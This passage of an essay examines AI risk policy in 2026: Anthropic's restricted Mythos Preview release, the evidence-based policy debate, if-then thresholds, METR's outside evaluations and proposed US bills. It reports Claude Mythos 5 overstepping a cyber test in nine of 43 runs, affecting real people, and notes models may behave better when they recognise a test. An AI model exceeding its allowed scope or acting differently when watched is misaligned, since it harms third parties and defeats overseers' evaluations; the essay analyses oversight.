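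Outside counts are valuable because Anthropic has an interest in these claims. In November, the security firm VulnCheck published a critical count, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed only about 4% of the flaws.

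That is a stronger criticism of Glasswing as a defence than of Anthropic's claims about the model. Fixing a flaw takes people's time, as curl's security team found when good reports replaced slop. However, some of the 4,866 reports may be minor or mistaken, so the total isn't a count of confirmed dangers.

Figures for all software can also be read in more than one way. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI and says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. The share is steady, but because the total doubled, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws.

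The Glasswing announcement names no threshold that Mythos Preview had crossed, so the restriction was a judgement about one model and not an if-then commitment. Anthropic did say in the announcement that a wider release would require safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output. Anthropic later released models such as Fable 5 to the public with safeguards of this kind. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use models that block less.

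OpenAI had held back a model for a similar reason in February 2019, when it released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built and published their own copy. Holding a model back therefore gives only temporary protection, and Anthropic likewise predicted that Mythos Preview's abilities would soon spread.

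Nobody in 2019 had a test that could show whether GPT-2's text would fool enough people to matter, so the alarm over GPT-2 is a poor reason to dismiss later warnings. Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview are easier to check, because a maintainer can run the attack and see whether the software crashes.

### How much evidence a rule needs

Governments have to decide how strong the evidence of a danger must be before they regulate an industry. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models, and said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models.

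Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should produce more of it. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release and publish more about their safety practices. They could also protect outside researchers who look for faults, and track harms after release. A 2024 version of the article set a stricter condition, that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies.

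Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a good record can mislead people about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even with a one in ten chance of disaster on each flight, there would have been a 39% chance of nine successful flights in a row.

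Casper and colleagues' comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is weaker. They show that some recent statements about AI sound very similar to those industries' calls for more research, which were meant to delay rules. But people who are honestly unsure use the same words as people who ask for proof in bad faith. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. Readers should have been told, but the ties don't show that the article was wrong.

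The more useful part of their paper distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. The paper proposes 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States only one, a national AI institute.

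The two groups mostly agree on process rules. Bommasani and colleagues' proposals would also make companies reveal more before and after release. The groups still disagree about when a government should forbid something, such as releasing a model above some threshold. Casper and colleagues may also underestimate the burden of process rules. They call the downside of registration practically negligible. This is plausible for a form, but not for a full outside assessment, which can take specialists weeks.

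The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If it waits for better evidence, it may leave people unprepared or lose the chance to prevent the harm. The evidence can also change quickly, as it did when cheating with AI at school went from negligible to widespread within a year.

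If-then rules ease the dilemma because legislators can agree on a costly measure now and apply it only if a test shows that a model has become dangerous. Sceptics who are sure this will never happen lose little by agreeing. But the rules work only if the test detects the danger in time.

### Tomorrow's models

A company that tests its models every few months has to act before one becomes dangerous, because the next model may cross the line between tests. If a capability doubles every d months and the company tests every m months, the warning should come at:

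warning level = dangerous level / 2^(m/d)

With a test every six months and a doubling every four months, the warning should come at about 35% of the dangerous level. But the formula assumes steady growth, and Anthropic warned in its August report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models and their training get bigger. Scores can also rise quickly; Carlini gives the example of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which the best result went from 55% to 92% in about a year.

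Some tests no longer show how strong the best models are. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, so METR also had to rely on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

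A released model can also become more dangerous without being retrained. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes a warning by Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A model below the threshold in April may therefore be above it in October because someone has built a better agent around it. The company can withdraw the model if it runs only on the company's own computers, but not once people have downloaded it. So a commitment like Carlini's has to allow for software that hasn't been built yet.

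### What a model tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked, which is separate from what it tends to do, sometimes called its propensity. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had disabled its cyber safeguards and, as was then their usual practice, given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

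While testing for an ability, the institute also found a tendency. Because there were only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could be between about 11% and 35%, and it would probably differ with the safeguards on. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

A model's propensities are hard to test because it may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic warns in its report that this may be more common than the company believes. Another difficulty is that many benchmarks meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly reflect its general ability, as Ren and colleagues found in a study cited by Casper and colleagues.

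In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case on this point for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They considered the danger that a model would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developers had not intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

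The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. Once a model could cause a catastrophe, its developer needs good evidence that it won't, and the reviewers found that evidence lacking.

### Models that the public can't try

In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's staff used its most capable model, which the Risk Report calls Model 2 and rates slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A programmer outside the company who used Claude all day had no more contact with Model 2 than someone who had never used a chatbot.

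The public relies mainly on outside evaluators in place of trying these models itself. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess agents that they used internally. In September, METR (2026) published a quicker assessment of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Two months later, it published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The terms of METR's work on Anthropic have varied considerably.

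| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September | scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days with the model | could review and edit it |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report | could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research, November | extensive non-public data | could redact it, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

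Even limited access can change an outsider's view. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made them think that its monitoring of its models was somewhat weaker than even a careful reader of the public version would have concluded. The public report did include some lapses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

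Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research might speed up everyone's. Still, the redactions mean the public can read METR's main conclusions but has to take much of the supporting evidence on trust.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and have access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into them. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it for money.

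Anthropic compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But American bank examiners work for regulators, and the law obliges banks to let them in, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Solaiman adds that access is not enough, because evaluators who use different methods get results that nobody can compare. Repeating a test may also require the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), which few companies will hand over.

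### Auditors and government evaluators in the United States

The US government has begun to ask for outside checks, so far mostly through voluntary promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January, so some auditors may start work before they have those standards to check against.

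The government has also made it hard for the public to judge its own tests. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models but did not release it publicly. Secrecy makes sense for individual test questions, since developers could train models on them, but it makes less sense for thresholds, because outsiders cannot argue that a secret threshold is too high or too low. In September, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on agents that had attacked other organisations, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

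Members of Congress have proposed making such checks a legal requirement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had passed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | sets no binding federal safety standards |
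| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | puts government evaluators inside AI companies, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

In Casper and colleagues' terms, each proposal combines process rules with at least one substantive power, the power to block a model. The government could base its use of that power on evidence from the evaluations, which partly answers the objection that it would be acting on speculation. The SAFE AI Act would also give evaluators a legal right to be in the building, whereas METR has no such right.

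Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Beliefs about ARC-AGI-3 became badly outdated in less than half that time, so the thresholds and tests would need frequent revision from the start. Until a law takes effect, evaluators can examine unreleased models only on terms the companies accept. Anthropic has said that by 15 December it will propose ways for governments to support evaluators inside AI companies, including how to fund them and protect their independence.
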